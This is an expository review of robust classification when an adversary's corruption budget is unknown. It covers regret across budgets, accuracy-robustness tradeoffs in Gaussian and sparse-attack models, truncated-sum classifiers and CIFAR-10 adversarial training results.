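# Robust classification when the adversary's corruption budget is unknown

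## Corruption budgets and the problem of not knowing them

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as a photograph or a description of a computer file, and returns a label. Robust classification is the part of machine learning that deals with inputs someone has tampered with. In a test-time attack, an adversary takes an input x whose correct label is y and submits an altered version x′ to a trained classifier, hoping for a wrong label. Researchers have to assume some limit on the tampering, because an adversary who could rewrite the whole input could swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog, and no classifier could defend against that. This limit is the adversary's budget, written b. Designers normally build for an assumed value of b, but *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) points out that a defender rarely knows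 the attack strength in advance, and that it may vary from one input or environment to the next.

### What the adversary may change

A malware detector might represent each program as a long list of yes/no features, such as whether the file imports a certain system function or contains a certain string. A malware author can flip a feature or two by adding an import that the program never uses, or by padding the file with harmless text. Every edit takes some work, and some edits would break the program. The natural budget here is a count of changed features: the adversary may change up to k of them to any values. An adversary who paints over k pixels of an image has the same kind of budget, though a colour pixel holds three numbers, so changing k pixels can change up to 3k coordinates. Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, name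 image recognition, language processing and malware detection as fields where such attacks work.

The other common budget lets the adversary change every coordinate, but none by more than ε. Photographs are the standard case. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, stores each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale these to the range 0 to 1 and typically test at ε = 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255. At 8/255, every colour value can shift by up to eight steps, which a person would hardly notice. Some authors instead limit the overall length of the change, which puts ε on a different scale.

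Resistance to one kind of change does not carry over to another. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked twenty CIFAR-10 defences under four measures of the size of a change. The defence that ranked first when the attack could shift every coordinate a little ranked in the bottom half under the other three. The problem of the unknown budget is narrower, because the defender knows what kind of change to expect but not how much.

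A third kind of budget limits how many training examples the adversary may alter or insert. The damage happens before the classifier receives any real input, so these attacks require different defences.

### An early model with a limit fixed in advance

*Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features* (Dekel, Shamir and Xiao, 2009) sets out the count-type budget in a form that is still recognisable. Its examples include a spam filter and a medical diagnosis system for patients who have not had every test. An earlier conference version with the same title (Dekel and Shamir, 2008) uses the example of a fingerprint lock smudged with grease. In the 2009 model, each feature has a value that reflects its importance. The adversary knows the classifier fully and, for each input separately, deletes a set of features whose total value is at most N. If every value is 1, N is the k of the malware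 example. The designer fixes N before training.

Their classifier is linear: it multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and takes the sign. Training requires the sign to be correct, by some margin, under every deletion that N permits. Listing a constraint for every deletion becomes impractical as the number of features grows, so they derived a much smaller linear program, which is exactly equivalent when every feature value is 0 or 1. They also capped the size of each weight, so the classifier has to rely on many features. The required margin is relevant to the unknown budget because it grows with the value of the surviving features, so the classifier also has to be more confident when the adversary deletes less than the limit.

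Capping the weights helped in a small synthetic test. The data had twenty ordinary features, with a fifth of the labels flipped at random, plus two extra features that were copies of the label. A support vector machine, the standard linear method of the time, made no errors when one copy was deleted. When both were deleted, its error rose to 47.7%, close to chance, because it had put essentially all its weight on the two copies. The classifier trained with N large enough to cover both copies had an error of 22%, which is close to the best possible with a fifth of the labels flipped at random.

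Dekel and colleagues also treated a weak form of corruption, in which the adversary chooses which features to corrupt and random noise replaces their values. In Beliaev and colleagues' model, the adversary also chooses the new values. In another synthetic test, with forty highly redundant features, Dekel and colleagues gave the simulated adversary the same budget N for which they had trained each classifier. This is a fair test of the method, but it does not show how well a classifier trained for N performs against an adversary with a budget of 2N.

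### Robust error, and what a wrong guess costs

The robust error of a classifier f at budget b is

R(f, b) = the probability, over inputs x with correct label y, that some x′ within budget b of x has f(x′) ≠ y.

When b = 0, robust error equals the ordinary error, R(f, 0). Robust accuracy is one minus robust error. Robust error depends on whether a damaging change exists, which usually cannot be checked exactly for a neural network, so experimenters run an attack and count how often it succeeds. An attack may fail only because it searched poorly, so measured robust accuracy is an upper estimate, and a stronger attack can only lower it.

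The robust error R(f, b) never falls as the budget b increases. A budget of 8 allows every change that a budget of 4 allows, so an input that the adversary can cause to be misclassified at 4 can also be misclassified at 8. The true budget is the limit that actually binds the adversary, and the tuned budget is the one for which the designer built or trained the classifier. Tuning high is safe in the sense that if a classifier tuned to 8 has a robust error of 30% at 8, its error is at most 30% at every smaller true budget, including zero.

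It may also be wasteful, since a 30% error rate on unattacked inputs is terrible if another classifier would get 5%. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) illustrates this with two linear classifiers on the same artificial data. One averages many coordinates and is very accurate unless the adversary can move each coordinate by a small amount. The other relies on a single coordinate and withstands much larger moves, up to but not including 1, but its accuracy is low even without an attack.

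Tuning too low has the opposite result, and the failure can be abrupt. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) uses the term "robustness cliff" for a sharp drop when the true budget slightly exceeds the tuned one. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) plotted R(f, b) against b for models trained to resist one radius. On two image collections, the slope changed at about that radius. They offer this only as a possible sign that training had pushed the inputs just past the threshold, and their caution seems appropriate given that the evidence is two curves.

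Suppose a defender has several specialists, which are classifiers each tuned to a different budget. The envelope E(b) is the lowest robust error that any of them achieves when the true budget is b. *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification* (2022) reports that, as one would expect, the video classifier tuned to b almost always has the lowest error at b. But in one of Hou and Liu's comparisons, the model trained at 8/255 narrowly beat the one trained at 4/255 on attacks of size 4/255. Because of such exceptions, the envelope uses the best specialist at each budget, even if it was tuned to a different one.

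The regret of a classifier f at b is R(f, b) − E(b), the price of not having known b. (A classifier that is not itself one of the specialists can have negative regret, if it beats them all.)

No specialist is guaranteed to have zero regret at every budget. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two disjoint sets of budgets, one can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier is better at every budget in the first set and the other is better at every budget in the second, so their performance curves can cross any number of times. The construction is artificial, but crossings also occur among published models. Testing at a single budget is still common. Risse and colleagues checked 22 robustness papers from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 gave results for only one budget.

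Scionis and colleagues use a more generous benchmark than the envelope. Their "defense frontier" counts an input as safe at ε if any model in the pool withstands the attack on that input. The frontier is at least as high as the best single model's accuracy at every ε, and reaching it would require knowing which model to trust for each input.

### Three aims that pull apart

A defender who does not know b still has to decide what to optimise. An obvious candidate, the smallest worst-case error over a range of budgets, turns out to be no help. Because robust error never falls as b grows, the worst case is always the top of the range, and the rule amounts to tuning for the largest budget and ignoring the rest. Three other aims make use of the whole curve, or at least of two points on it:

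- the smallest worst regret: choose f to minimise the largest value of R(f, b) − E(b) over the range;
- the best average: give each budget b a probability p(b) and minimise the sum of p(b) · R(f, b);
- the best ordinary accuracy above a floor: minimise R(f, 0) among classifiers whose robust accuracy at some stated budget reaches a required level.

With invented error rates for three specialists, in per cent, one can see the aims come apart.

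| Specialist tuned to | No attack | Small budget | Large budget | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 | 30 | 90 | 40 |
| Small budget | 10 | 22 | 66 | 16 |
| Large budget | 18 | 26 | 50 | 13 |

The envelope is 5% error with no attack, 22% at the small budget and 50% at the large budget. The large-budget specialist has the lowest worst regret, at 13 points. If the defender believes that 80% of inputs are not attacked, 15% face the small budget and 5% face the large one, the no-attack specialist has the lowest average error. Its average is 13.0%, compared with 14.6% for the small-budget specialist and 20.8% for the large-budget specialist. If the defender requires a robust accuracy of at least 30% at the large budget, the no-attack specialist fails. Of the other two, the small-budget specialist has the better ordinary accuracy.

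All three answers are correct because the criteria measure different things. Worst regret doesn't depend on how likely each budget is, so a large attack that almost never happens can determine the choice. The average weights each budget by its probability, so it is only as good as the probabilities. If the defender changes them to 50%, 30% and 20%, the specialist for the small budget has the best average. The floor leaves out all budgets between zero and the stated budget, and all budgets above it.

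Worst regret also depends on judgement, because somebody has to choose the range of budgets. If the large budget were left out of the table, the specialist for the small budget would have the lowest worst regret, at 5 points.

Some evaluations assign probabilities to corruption budgets implicitly. Scionis and colleagues rank defences by the area under the accuracy curve, which avoids the need to choose a reference ε. But the area over a fixed range is an average that counts every radius equally, and few defenders would consider a barely visible change and a gross one equally likely. Scionis and colleagues warn that the area does not show where along the curve a defence is strong, and advise users to consider which part matters to them.

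### Training, proofs and attacks

Adversarial training is the usual way to produce a specialist. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes it as a minimax problem of finding the parameters that minimise the loss after the adversary has maximised it within the budget. In practice the two steps alternate. For each batch of training examples, an attack algorithm repeatedly nudges the inputs in the direction that raises the loss and pulls them back whenever they leave the permitted region, whose size is set by the tuned budget. The training algorithm then updates the classifier on the altered inputs with their original labels. Count-type budgets offer no smooth direction to follow, so Beliaev and colleagues search randomly for damaging changes, add the successful ones to the training set and replace them periodically as the classifier changes.

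Adversarial training gives no guarantee, but a certificate proves that the prediction for a single input cannot change under any attack up to a stated budget. For a linear classifier, if no coordinate can move by more than ε, the score cannot move by more than ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the label cannot change if the score is further from zero than that. Dividing the score's distance from zero by the sum of the absolute weights therefore gives the radius below which the input is safe, and this does not require knowing the true budget. Neural networks need more sophisticated methods, such as randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes the most common answer. The defender still has to choose the amount of noise beforehand. Because a certified label can still be wrong, only inputs that are both correctly classified and certified up to a budget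 b count towards the lower bound on robust accuracy at b, while accuracy under an actual attack gives an upper bound.

The strength of the evidence from a failed attack depends on what the attack targeted. An adaptive attack targets the whole defence, including any rule that combines votes and any selector (a rule that decides which classifier handles an input). *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) tests such an attack on a network with several branches and a module that chooses among them. The attack maximises the network's loss plus λ times the module's loss, so as to send the video down the wrong branch as well. It did less damage than the ordinary attack, and the paper counts this in the defence's favour. This is weak evidence, because with λ = 0 the joint attack reduces to an attack on the network alone, so a well-tuned version should never do worse than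 that. The result may only mean that the two losses were combined poorly. Discrete choices between branches are also difficult for gradient-based attacks, since a small change in the input usually does not alter the choice. Scionis and colleagues name this as a limitation of their own pool of attacks, which are all gradient-based and do not faithfully evaluate defences with non-differentiable parts.

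## When tolerating a larger budget costs accuracy

Suppose 40% of inputs belong to class + and sit at the point 0 on a line, while the other 60% belong to class − and sit at the point 1. A classifier that answers + at 0 and − at 1 makes no errors when the adversary's budget is 0. An adversary with a budget of 1 can move every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0, which makes this classifier wrong on every input. A classifier that always answers − has an error of 40% at both budgets.

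The envelope for these two specialists is 0% at budget 0 and 40% at budget 1. No deterministic classifier reaches both values, because zero error at budget 0 requires answering + at 0 and − at 1, which gives 100% error at budget 1. Combining the specialists by a vote or a selector does not help, because any fixed combination is still a function of x and must give one of four possible pairs of answers at the two points. The two pairs not yet mentioned have higher error at both budgets than always answering −, so the smallest worst regret for a deterministic classifier is 40 points. A classifier that randomizes, separating the points with probability 0.4 and otherwise answering −, has an expected error of 24% at budget 0 and 64% at budget 1, which lowers the regret to 24 points at both budgets.

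*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) generalises the reasoning behind the 40%. If an adversary can turn a + example and a − example into the same input, every classifier gets at least one of the two wrong. When the two classes are equally common, each + example can be paired with a − example. The lowest robust error that any classifier can have is exactly half the fraction of pairs that the adversary can make identical, under the pairing that makes this fraction largest.

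That bound describes how fast the envelope has to rise, not whether there is a trade-off between budgets. In the two-point example, a budget of one half lets the adversary move both classes to 0.5, so no classifier can have an error below 40% there. But a classifier that answers + below 0.5 and − from 0.5 upwards has the lowest possible error at both budget 0 and budget one half, so a defender who had to cover only those two budgets would lose nothing by not knowing which one applied. The conflict with budget 0 starts at budget 1, where the adversary can make each class look exactly like the other.

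### One strong feature and a hundred weak ones

Real inputs have many features, and the conflict is usually over which ones to use. In the standard model of this choice, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x has d coordinates. Coordinate i is yμᵢ plus independent normal noise with variance 1, so x ~ N(yμ, I). The adversary can move every coordinate by up to ε.

Take a linear classifier that answers with the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, the sum of the products wᵢxᵢ. When y = +1, the best attack lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, as in the certificate for linear classifiers. The attacked score is normal with mean ⟨w, μ⟩ − ε‖w‖₁ and standard deviation ‖w‖₂, the length of the weight vector. The case y = −1 is the mirror image, so the robust error is

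R(w, ε) = Φ̄((⟨w, μ⟩ − ε‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖₂),

where Φ̄(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t.

If all the means are positive, negative weights never help, and the numerator becomes the sum of wᵢ(μᵢ − ε). A coordinate with μᵢ below ε can only reduce the numerator, so its best weight is zero. For the remaining coordinates, the fraction is largest when the weights are proportional to μᵢ − ε, so the optimal weights are wᵢ = max(μᵢ − ε, 0), and their error is Φ̄(‖w‖₂).

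No nonlinear classifier does better than the linear rule at the budget for which these weights are optimal. Bhagoji and colleagues prove this by having the adversary shift the two class means towards each other as far as ε allows. This leaves an ordinary classification problem with two closer normal distributions, where the lowest possible error equals that of the linear rule. They also point out that the optimal classifier depends on the budget, so a defender faces a trade-off between accuracy without an attack and accuracy under attack.

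Suppose one coordinate has mean 1.5 and a hundred others have mean 0.2. The formula gives these errors, in percent, for classifiers tuned to three values of ε.

| Tuned budget | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 5.1 | 53.2 | 41.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.3 | 34.6 | 23.1 |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 8.1 | 11.5 | 6.1 |

The classifier tuned to 0.3 uses only the strong coordinate because an adversary with ε = 0.3 can shift the mean of each weak coordinate from 0.2 to −0.1, so that it points slightly towards the wrong class. Under this attack, the strong coordinate adds 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 to the average score of the classifier tuned to 0, and the hundred weak coordinates together subtract 100 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 2. The average score is therefore −0.2, which puts the classifier's error above one half.

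Without an attack, though, the weak coordinates improve accuracy. The strong coordinate alone puts each class mean 1.5 standard deviations from zero, and all 101 together put it 2.5 away. Discarding the weak ones raises the ordinary error from 0.6% to 6.7%. This increase comes entirely from tuning for a large budget, because the example assumes enough training data and computing power, and a designer who knows the distribution exactly.

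The loss in accuracy also stops growing, because any tuned budget from 0.2 up to 1.5 gives the same classifier. Only one weight is left, and its size does not affect the sign. Budgets below 0.2 allow a compromise. Tuning to 0.18 keeps a very small weight on each weak coordinate and gives errors of 3.7%, 6.3% and 15.0%. Its worst regret against the three specialists in the table is 3.5 points, lower than any of theirs.

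A nonlinear rule may reduce the trade-off further. *Generalized Likelihood Ratio Test for Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Testing* (Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani, 2021) studies the same model and proposes estimating the attack along with the label. For each class, the test finds the permitted change that best explains the received input, so a coordinate's distance from the class mean counts only by the amount it exceeds ε. The test then picks the class with the smaller sum of squared excesses. Because it discards no coordinates beforehand, it can still use the weak ones when the attack is weaker than expected.

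According to Puranik and colleagues, the error of this test at the full budget approaches the optimum as the number of coordinates grows. In their simulations, it was competitive at the full budget and better than the optimal linear rule under weaker attacks. Those simulation results can't hold for every mix of features. In the example with 101 coordinates, the test tuned to 0.3 has an error of about 1% without an attack but close to 50% at ε = 0.3, compared with 11.5% for the linear rule, because the attack has reversed the weak coordinates and they still contribute to the decision. The test may therefore be a poor compromise when weak features greatly outnumber strong ones.

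### When the same classifier is best at every budget

The trade-off depends on how the adversary's limit relates to the noise. If the adversary can instead move the whole input by a Euclidean distance of ε, the best attack lowers the score by ε‖w‖₂. The score's standard deviation is ‖w‖₂, so the loss is ε standard deviations for every choice of weights. The weights wᵢ = μᵢ are then optimal at every ε, and not knowing the budget does not reduce accuracy. Bhagoji and colleagues trace non-robust features in this model to a mismatch between the distance measure that limits the adversary and the one that governs the spread of the data.

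This result requires the classes to be equally common. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) restates an earlier formula and also covers unequal class probabilities, for which the optimal robust classifier is still linear but has an offset. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, derive optimal robust classifiers for two and three classes with arbitrary imbalance, and find that the trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy grows as the classes become less balanced.

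An example with a single coordinate, x, shows why. Let class + make up 10% of cases, with class means of +1.5 and −1.5 and a noise variance of 1. The best ordinary classifier predicts + when x exceeds ln 9 / (2 × 1.5), or about 0.73. An adversary with ε = 1 effectively moves the means to +0.5 and −0.5. This weakens the evidence from x, so the rarity of class + should count for more, and the best threshold rises to ln 9 / (2 × 0.5), or about 2.20.

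With no attack, the first threshold gives an error of 3.4% and the second 7.6%. With ε = 1, the errors are 15.7% and 9.9%. The classifier tuned to the attack, which uses the second threshold, recognises only about a quarter of the + cases even without an attack. Under attack, it barely improves on always answering −, which has an error of 10%. If the classes were equally common, both thresholds would be zero, so the same classifier would be best with or without the attack.

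### Dropping the extremes when a few coordinates are arbitrary

If a malware author can set any k features to arbitrary values, a linear classifier fails completely at k = 1, because the author can push one feature far enough to outweigh all the others. Shrinking the weights doesn't help unless they shrink to zero.

The remedy is the truncated sum, which comes from robust statistics. The classifier still computes one term per coordinate, but it drops the k largest and the k smallest terms before adding the rest. With k = 1, the truncated sum of 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. If an adversary replaces the 2 with 1,000, the truncated sum becomes 1 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 13, while the ordinary sum rises from 16 to 1,014.

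The adversary still has some influence, because a change affects which terms survive, but this influence is limited. If no original term is larger than M in size, then at most k forged terms can exceed M, and the truncation removes them, so every surviving term is at most M in size. The truncated sum of the altered input therefore differs from the full sum of the original by at most 8kM.

Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2022), in *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution*, work out how large k can be before this breaks down. In their model, every coordinate is equally informative, with xᵢ = yμ + zᵢ and independent noise zᵢ from one known distribution. They set μ = c/√d for a constant c so that the problem doesn't become trivially easy as the number of coordinates d grows. The best error without an attack then converges to a constant, which is Φ̄(c) for normal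 noise of variance 1. Each term in their truncated sum is the log-likelihood ratio of class + to class − for that coordinate's value.

The result is a sharp threshold for k at √d. If k stays below d^(1/2 − δ) for some fixed δ > 0, the error of the truncated classifier under attack converges to the best error without an attack. If k stays above d^(1/2 + δ), no classifier does better than guessing in the limit. The theorem requires the noise density to be smooth and positive everywhere, with some limit on how fast its logarithm varies. The normal distribution and many others meet these conditions.

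A rough count shows where √d comes from. The signal adds up to d × c/√d = c√d, and the random noise in the sum is also of order √d. Each change shifts the truncated sum by an amount that grows only very slowly with d, so if the adversary makes far fewer than √d changes, their total effect is small compared with the noise. About √d changes are enough to hide the label, because each coordinate has nearly the same distribution under + and −, and the adversary only has to remove the difference. With normal noise and c = 1, replacing a coordinate's value with probability of about 0.8/√d makes the two distributions identical. Doing this to all d coordinates takes about 0.8√d changes on average and removes all information about the label.

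A defender who does not know k can use a classifier that drops d^0.49 terms from each end. Its robust error at a budget of d^0.49 converges to the best error without an attack, which no classifier can beat. Its error at smaller budgets is no higher, so its regret goes to zero at every budget up to d^0.49. Far above √d all classifiers are useless, so choosing this one loses nothing there either. Delgosha and colleagues also conclude that accuracy and robustness do not trade off in this setting.

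Setting the truncation level too low still lets the adversary decide the answer. If the adversary can change even one more value than the classifier drops from each end, an arbitrary value can survive the truncation and determine the output.

### Unequal features bring the conflict back

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2021), also studies unequal features. It proposes a classifier called FilTrun, short for filtration and truncation, which first discards some coordinates and then applies a truncated weighted sum to the rest. The paper proves that FilTrun is asymptotically optimal for a known budget k when the noise is independent across coordinates.

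FilTrun discards the strongest coordinates, whereas the classifier does the reverse when every coordinate can move a little. Let the strength νᵢ of coordinate i be its mean divided by its noise level. To erase the label from a weak coordinate, the adversary has to change it with a probability roughly proportional to νᵢ. This removes νᵢ² from the squared signal, so each change does the most damage where νᵢ is largest. An adversary should start with those coordinates, and the defender has to assume they are lost. The 2021 paper's rule is to discard coordinates from the strongest down until their strengths add up to about k log d.

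A defender can sometimes tolerate a larger budget while losing almost no accuracy. In one example, a single coordinate has strength d^(−1/3) and all the others are equal, with strengths of order d^(−1/2). Discarding the strong coordinate raises the budget that the bound allows from just under d^(1/3) to just under √d. The share of the signal lost vanishes as d grows, so the defender can discard that coordinate whatever the budget is.

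The conflict appears when the signal is spread over many levels of strength. Another of their examples arranges the coordinates in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Every block carries the same share of the squared signal, so a coordinate in a large block is much weaker than one in a small block. The squared signal adds up to 1, which makes the best error without an attack Φ̄(1), or 15.9%. An adversary with k = d^a can erase the strongest blocks up to a share 2a of the squared signal, as long as a is below one half. The lowest possible robust error is then Φ̄(√(1 − 2a)). (The paper prints this formula without the square root, which does not agree with its own theorem.)

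| Budget k | Share of squared signal discarded | Lowest robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 15.9% |
| d^(1/8) | 1/4 | 19.3% |
| d^(1/4) | 1/2 | 24.0% |
| d^(3/8) | 3/4 | 30.9% |
| well above √d | all | 50% |

FilTrun tuned to a budget of d^(3/8) discards three quarters of the squared signal, so its error is 30.9% even without an attack, a regret of 15 points at budget 0. When tuned to a smaller budget, it keeps more of the signal but drops fewer terms from each end, so d^(3/8) arbitrary changes defeat it completely.

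The trade-off in this example applies even to a classifier that uses the strong coordinates when they look untouched and ignores them otherwise. The rising errors in the table don't show this, since they only give the best result at each budget separately. It holds because the adversary can do more than erase the strong blocks. With a similar number of changes, it can make them look just like untouched blocks from the opposite class. Three quarters of the squared signal then points the wrong way and one quarter points the right way, so the best ordinary classifier has an error of Φ(0.5), the probability that a standard normal variable is below 0.5, or about 69%. Any classifier that nearly matches its accuracy without an attack has to agree with it on almost all natural-looking inputs. The forged inputs look natural, so any such classifier also has a high error on them.

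Filtration takes a lot of computation because it must consider so many sets of coordinates. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2024), in *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, explain that optimising the weights of a truncated classifier for a given k has the same effect, since the optimisation can set the weights of vulnerable coordinates to zero. This makes the method practical, but the weights still depend on k. The paper also bounds how much worse weights learned from n training examples can be than the best weights. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound grows like √(dk/n), so tuning for a larger budget may also take more data.

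### What changes when the number of coordinates is finite

The √d threshold describes a limit, and the proven guarantees are very weak at realistic sizes. With d equal coordinates, the 2021 bound on the robust error is

1/√(2 log d) + Φ̄(1 − 16k√(2 log d)/√d).

For d = 1,000,000, the first term alone is 0.19, and the bound is below one half only up to k = 5, although √d is 1,000. For d = 784, the number of pixels in a small image of a handwritten digit, the bound guarantees nothing even for k = 1.

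The bound is loose, so we calculate the error directly for an example. Suppose there are 10,000 coordinates with mean 0.01 and normal noise of variance 1. Their sum has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 100, so the error without an attack is 15.9%. The classifier drops 10 terms from each end, and the adversary makes 10 changes, which is only a tenth of √d. The best attack on a + input replaces the 10 largest values with very negative ones. Truncation removes these forged values, but it also removes the 10 largest remaining values. The sum therefore loses the 20 largest original values, which add up to about 63, and the error more than doubles to about 36%.

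In this example, it helps to truncate far more than the budget seems to require. Dropping 1,000 terms from each end lowers the error at 10 changes to about 25%, because the values that the attack pushes out of the sum are now much less extreme. The error without an attack rises, but only from 15.9% to 16.6%, so a defender who is unsure of the budget should clearly prefer the heavier truncation. The theory sets the truncation level equal to the budget, which is convenient for proofs but may not be the best choice at a given size.

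The evidence from neural networks is similar but less certain. Beliaev and colleagues replaced the first layer of a network for handwritten digits with a truncated version that drops 10 terms from each end, and trained it against attacks on 10 pixels. Without an attack, its accuracy was 98.7%, compared with 99.3% for a network trained without an adversary. Under an attack allowed 5,000 queries per image, its accuracy was 93.0% when the attack could change 3 pixels, 81.8% at 5 and 58.8% at 8.

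Little accuracy is lost without an attack, as the theory would suggest, but accuracy under attack is far from constant for budgets below √784 = 28 pixels. These figures are upper estimates, since with only 300 queries the attack at 8 pixels had left accuracy at 85.9%. Beliaev and colleagues did not train a network for 3 pixels, so there is no way to tell how much of the loss at 3 pixels comes from tuning for 10.

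### Learning without a formula for the data

In all these examples the designer knows the form of the distribution. In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) consider a designer who has n labelled examples and makes only general assumptions about their distribution. Inputs lie in the d-dimensional unit cube, and the adversary can move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε. Let η(x) be the probability that an input at x belongs to class 1, so that the best ordinary classifier predicts class 1 wherever η(x) is at least one half. They measure every classifier's excess error, with or without an attack, relative to the ordinary error of that best classifier.

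A classifier can fail under attack because it misclassifies the original input or because the input lies within ε of a point where its answer changes. Zhang and colleagues prove that the excess error under attack lies between half the sum and the full sum of the ordinary excess error and the probability that the classifier's answer changes within ε of an input.

The trade-off comes from small regions where η rises slightly above one half. If η has smoothness β and the region has width h, the rise is of order h^β, so predicting 0 throughout the region adds about h^(β+1) to the ordinary error. Predicting 1 there creates a boundary, and the adversary can exploit every input within ε of it, which adds about ε to the error under attack. Predicting 0 is therefore better under attack when the region is narrower than about ε^(1/(β+1)). With β = 1 and ε = 0.01, this width is around 0.1, ten times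 the attack radius. A classifier built for the best ordinary accuracy would predict 1 in many of these narrower regions.

The precise result needs the following assumptions:

- η has smoothness βⱼ in direction j, which for βⱼ ≤ 1 means that moving by t in that direction changes η by at most a constant times t^βⱼ. Write β₋ for the smallest βⱼ, β₊ for the largest and β̄ for their harmonic mean.
- Near-ties are rare: the probability that η(x) is within t of one half is at most C·t^α.
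- The density of inputs lies between two positive constants throughout the cube.
- The exponents satisfy αβ̄ ≤ d, α·min(1, β₊) ≤ 1, β₋ ≤ 1 and αβ₋ < 1, and C is large enough.

The best ordinary excess error that a classifier can guarantee for all such distributions is of order n^(−β̄(1+α)/(2β̄+d)). Under attack, the best guarantee is the same quantity plus a term of order ε^(β₋(1+α)/(β₋+1)). That extra term remains even if the designer knows the distribution. One classifier cannot achieve both rates when ε shrinks with n but stays well above

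n^(−β̄(β₋+1)/(β₋(2β̄+d))).

In this range, if a classifier has the best ordinary rate, its guarantee under attack is worse than the optimum by a factor that grows without limit.

Achieving the best ordinary excess error can increase the excess error under attack by a factor that grows very slowly with the sample size n. Zhang and colleagues work out the one-dimensional case with β = 1, α = 1/2 and ε = n^(−1/2), where the conflict begins at radii of order n^(−2/3). The best ordinary excess error is of order n^(−1/2), but a classifier that achieves it has an excess error under attack of order n^(−1/3). The best possible order under attack is n^(−3/8), and a classifier that achieves it must have an ordinary excess error of that order too. The increase under attack is therefore a factor of n^(1/24), which, ignoring constants, takes about 17 million examples to reach 2.

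Their simulations suggest that the loss of ordinary accuracy from preparing for an attack can also be modest. With 400 training examples, they chose the amount of smoothing either by ordinary accuracy on held-out data or by accuracy under attacks of a known radius. Under attack, the second method's advantage grew with the radius, while its ordinary excess error rose only slightly, and only at the larger radii.

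## Choosing one training budget from measured losses

No formula gives a neural network's error at each budget, so a defender has to train several specialists and measure their errors. Hou and Liu trained a separate network for each of five budgets, 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and tested every network at all five. (They also tested an ensemble of these networks and single networks trained for many budgets, which later sections cover.) A defender who can deploy only one specialist can use their tables to work out which budget to train for.

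### Five specialists on CIFAR-10

The main comparison uses ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network with about 11 million parameters. The attack, PGD-20, takes 20 steps of projected gradient descent. Adversarial training uses the same kind of step to alter its training images. Accuracies are percentages, and budgets are in units of 1/255.

| Trained at | No attack | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
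| 0 | 95.09 | 57.86 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 93.09 | 86.80 | 76.80 | 51.01 | 20.50 |
| 2 | 91.11 | 85.81 | 79.28 | 61.39 | 28.68 |
| 4 | 88.51 | 83.92 | 78.61 | 65.51 | 36.57 |
| 8 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 |

Moving from ordinary training to a training budget of 1/255 gives by far the best tradeoff. It lowers ordinary accuracy by 2 points and raises accuracy at a corruption budget of 2/255 from 9% to 77%. Increasing the training budget from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers ordinary accuracy by another 4.4 points and raises accuracy at a corruption budget of 8/255 by only 6.5 points.

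Subtracting each entry from the highest in its column gives the regrets, in percentage points.

| Trained at | No attack | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 70.3 | 65.6 | 43.1 | 70.3 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 14.7 | 22.6 | 22.6 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| 8 | 11.0 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 |

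Training at 4/255 has the smallest worst regret, 6.6 points. Its regrets at the two ends of the range are almost equal, at 6.58 points without an attack and 6.53 at 8/255. In the table, ordinary accuracy always falls and accuracy at 8/255 always rises as the training budget grows. If that also holds between the tested values, a smaller budget such as 3/255 would have a higher regret at 8/255, and a larger one such as 5/255 would have a higher regret without an attack, so neither could have a noticeably smaller worst regret.

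Training at 4/255 also has the highest plain average over the five columns, at 70.6%, compared with 69.8% for 8/255 and 69.3% for 2/255. But a plain average gives unattacked inputs only a fifth of the weight. If half the inputs are unattacked and the rest are spread evenly over the four attack sizes, training at 2/255 wins by 77.45% to 77.33%. Hou and Liu give one figure per cell with no spread between repeated runs, and a 0.12-point lead is too small to mean much.

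With the attacked inputs still spread evenly over the four sizes, the best choice depends on the share of unattacked inputs as follows.

| Share of inputs not attacked | Best training budget |
|---|---|
| below 2% | 8/255 |
| 2% to 48% | 4/255 |
| 48% to 72% | 2/255 |
| 72% to 95% | 1/255 |
| above 95% | 0 |

Most image classifiers probably receive far more ordinary images than attacks, which would put them in the last two rows. But these shares can change, because an adversary who discovers that an undefended network fails on nearly every image at 4/255 has a good reason to attack more often.

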